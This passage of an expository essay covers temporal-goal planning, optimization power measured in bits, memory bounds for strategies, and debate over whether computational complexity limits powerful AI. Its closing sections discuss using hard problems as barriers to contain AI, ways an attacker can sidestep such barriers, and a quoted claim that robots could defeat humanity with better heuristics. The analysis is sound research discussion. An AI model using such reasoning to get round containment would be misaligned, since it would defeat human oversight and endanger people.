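Planners can still apply relaxation to temporal goals after translating them into reachability goals, as De Giacomo and colleagues do for goals about the past. De Giacomo and Rubin point out that the games in their method are also reachability problems, so planners' existing heuristics and solvers apply to them directly.

The quality of the resulting estimates depends on the translation. Take the errand "visit A before B, and never enter C", which needs three steps: enter A, leave A, enter B. Suppose a translation stores the fact "has not entered B too early", which is true at the start and becomes false if the robot goes to B first. A planner that ignores deletions misses this change and estimates that the goal is one step away. If the translation instead stores the state of the errand's three-state automaton, the estimate is two steps, because the robot must enter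 A to reach state 2 before entering B can take it to state 3. This estimate still omits the step of leaving A.

A planner can relax a problem in an unpredictable world by letting the agent choose the outcomes. This makes the world predictable, but it removes the main source of difficulty. For example, the earlier goal was to switch on a light exactly if somebody is ever going to call. If the agent also chooses whether somebody calls, it can succeed with the light on or off, but no strategy can guarantee the goal when an opponent makes that choice.

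### Goal languages as a measure of generality

The size of a searcher's goal language is a poor measure of how general the searcher is. A program that reads any LTL formula and prints "don't know" accepts every LTL goal but solves none. FF accepts only goals about the final state, but with Baier and McIlraith's translation it solved most of their temporal goals. A better description would specify which combinations of world and goal a searcher can solve, how much time and memory it needs, and how often it is wrong.

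A system that handles many goals may not use search for all of them. *Searching for Search* compares a chess program that looks up openings in a book with one that examines the consequences of moves. The searching program can be much shorter, but it takes more computation to run. If a system contains a general-purpose search algorithm, the target should be an input to that algorithm, and researchers might be able to find the part of the system that supplies the target. Even a system trained for a single goal might contain such a part, because breaking the goal into subproblems creates new targets.

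### Optimization power in bits

Another approach is to rate a searcher by its results. In 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization power in bits. Rank all N possible outcomes from best to worst, and let k be the number that are at least as good as the one achieved, including that outcome itself. The optimization power is then

−log₂(k/N)

An outcome that barely makes the best half scores 1 bit, and one that barely makes the best quarter scores 2 bits. The single best of 1,048,576 (2^20) outcomes scores 20 bits. *Searching for Search* likewise counts finding one solution among 2^N candidates as N bits of optimization.

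These scores don't measure how hard it is to achieve a goal. Compare a world of 20 independent switches with the 20-digit binary counter. Both have 1,048,576 states and start with everything off. If outcomes are ranked only by whether they satisfy the goal, the scores are as follows:

| World | Goal | Optimization power | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | all 20 on | 20 bits | 20 steps |
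| Counter | all 20 digits on | 20 bits | 1,048,575 steps |
| Counter | highest digit on | 1 bit | 524,288 steps |

The counter's plans are long, but the planner never has to choose between actions. Search difficulty does differ between two goals in a world of 1,000 switches. The first goal is to turn on every switch, and the second is to set the switches to satisfy a 3-SAT formula that has exactly one solution. Both goals score 1,000 bits and need at most 1,000 steps. The plan for the first is obvious, but finding one for the second requires solving the formula, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all such formulas. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in the 1980s that a fast method for formulas with at most one solution would give a fast randomized method for every problem in NP.

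The score also depends on how finely the outcomes are ranked. If outcomes with more switches on always rank higher, an outcome with 10 of 20 on scores about 0.8 bits, and one with 19 on scores 15.6. Turning on the last switch adds 4.4 bits, although it takes one step, like turning on any other.

For endless goals, the outcomes are infinite traces, so the share must be a probability. Suppose a coin toss at each step determines whether the robot is in B. "Keep returning to B forever" has probability 1 and scores zero bits, while "eventually be in B and stay there" has probability 0 and scores infinitely many bits. Yet a robot that can enter B and stay there can achieve both goals with the same plan.

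A system can get a high score without searching. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on research into the foundations of agency, lists a bottle cap among the difficult cases for any definition. The cap keeps the water in a tiny part of the space it could spread through, but people wouldn't normally call it an optimizer. According to the page, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

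### Finding a strategy and running it

The time bounds for synthesis apply to programs that start with a goal and have to find a strategy. An agent may avoid this search because evolution, training or an engineer has already supplied the strategy, but it still needs enough memory to run the strategy. In De Giacomo and Rubin's game about n-bit room codes, every correct strategy needs at least 2^n bits of memory, counting any notes on paper, however the agent obtained it. That is about 141 terabytes for 50-bit codes and about 10^30 bits for 100-bit codes.

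The memory bound assumes that the agent must act correctly on runs of any length. An agent that has received a million 100-bit codes can store the whole list in 12.5 megabytes. In general, an agent needs no more memory than it takes to record the trace so far, although computing the next action from that record may be slow. The agent needs exponential memory only if the environment presents exponentially many codes.

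Allowing mistakes can reduce the memory further. A Bloom filter, a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set, needs about ten bits per code if it is allowed to wrongly report 1% of new codes as already heard. For a million codes, that is about 1.2 megabytes. The filter gives no advantage once the agent has heard most of the 2^n possible codes, since an exact table needs only one bit per possible code.

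### Does complexity limit powerful AI?

Some writers argue that computational complexity will prevent AI from becoming very powerful. The technologist Ramez Naam considers the possibility that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the general argument, which depends on five premises:

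1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than other agents.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern considers all five questionable or false. Hardness results usually concern exact solutions to every instance, but an agent can specialise, accept approximations or change the problem. Programs have found optimal travelling-salesman tours of up to 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the optimum. A company whose warehouse robots navigate badly can change the problem by painting lines on the floor for them to follow.

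Gwern adds that complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two agents with the same asymptotic limits can differ greatly in speed. Small advantages can also accumulate. By Gwern's calculation, a chess program that would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. As for Naam's example, an AI could always produce an equally intelligent one by copying itself. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly says that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI.

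Most of the ways around hardness that Gwern lists give up either full generality or guaranteed correctness, so they are compatible with the theorem about LTL synthesis. The theorem shows that an agent has to give something up, and Gwern argues that a powerful agent can tolerate the loss.

One reply is that complexity classes are still useful evidence. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Complexity no bar to AI*, a commenter objected to the claim that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about its practical difficulty. For example, knowing that a computer can sort n items in about n log n steps is a good reason to expect sorting to be easy. The person who posted the claim later withdrew the strong version of it.

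Some ways around hardness also work less well for rich goal languages. Gwern suggests randomized algorithms and quantum computers, but neither can solve LTL synthesis in polynomial time in the worst case. Every problem that either can solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE, while LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete and therefore outside PSPACE.

Extra computing power also helps less as the growth gets steeper. The table shows the largest problem size n that an agent can handle with 2^32 steps, about 4.3 billion, and with roughly a million times as many:

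| Steps required | With 2^32 steps | With 2^52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 65,536 | about 67 million |
| 2^n | 32 | 52 |
| 2^(2^n) | 5 | 5 |

Premise 3 is therefore correct for problems where every instance requires this much work. It doesn't follow that a powerful agent has to solve such problems.

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argued that discovering proofs is inherently difficult for any computing system because no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the standard axioms. They described the AI successes they examined as brute-force searches that established statements of the simple form "there is a number with a certain checkable property". In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which they had listed as an open question. The hypothesis is equivalent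 to a statement that *every* whole number has a certain checkable property, so finding one example couldn't have proved it. The theorem that Dean and Naibo rely on still holds, but it didn't show which open questions AI could answer.

Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that hard problems constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain people, and suggests using such problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers do to keep out eavesdroppers. But cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, and a completeness result guarantees only that some inputs are hard. Assumptions about hardness can also turn out to be false, as the exponential-time hypothesis did in October 2026, when OpenAI published its algorithm for 3-SAT. An attacker may also be able to get around a secure cipher without breaking it. Gwern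 points out that the US National Security Agency has done this by tapping cables, tampering with hardware and exploiting software bugs.

Hardness also limits an AI's opponents. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson as saying that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than ours. Go programs already beat the best human players without computing perfect play. The 2EXPTIME bound for synthesis applies to finding a strategy that succeeds in every possible environment, but a strategy that fails in some environments can still beat every human opponent.
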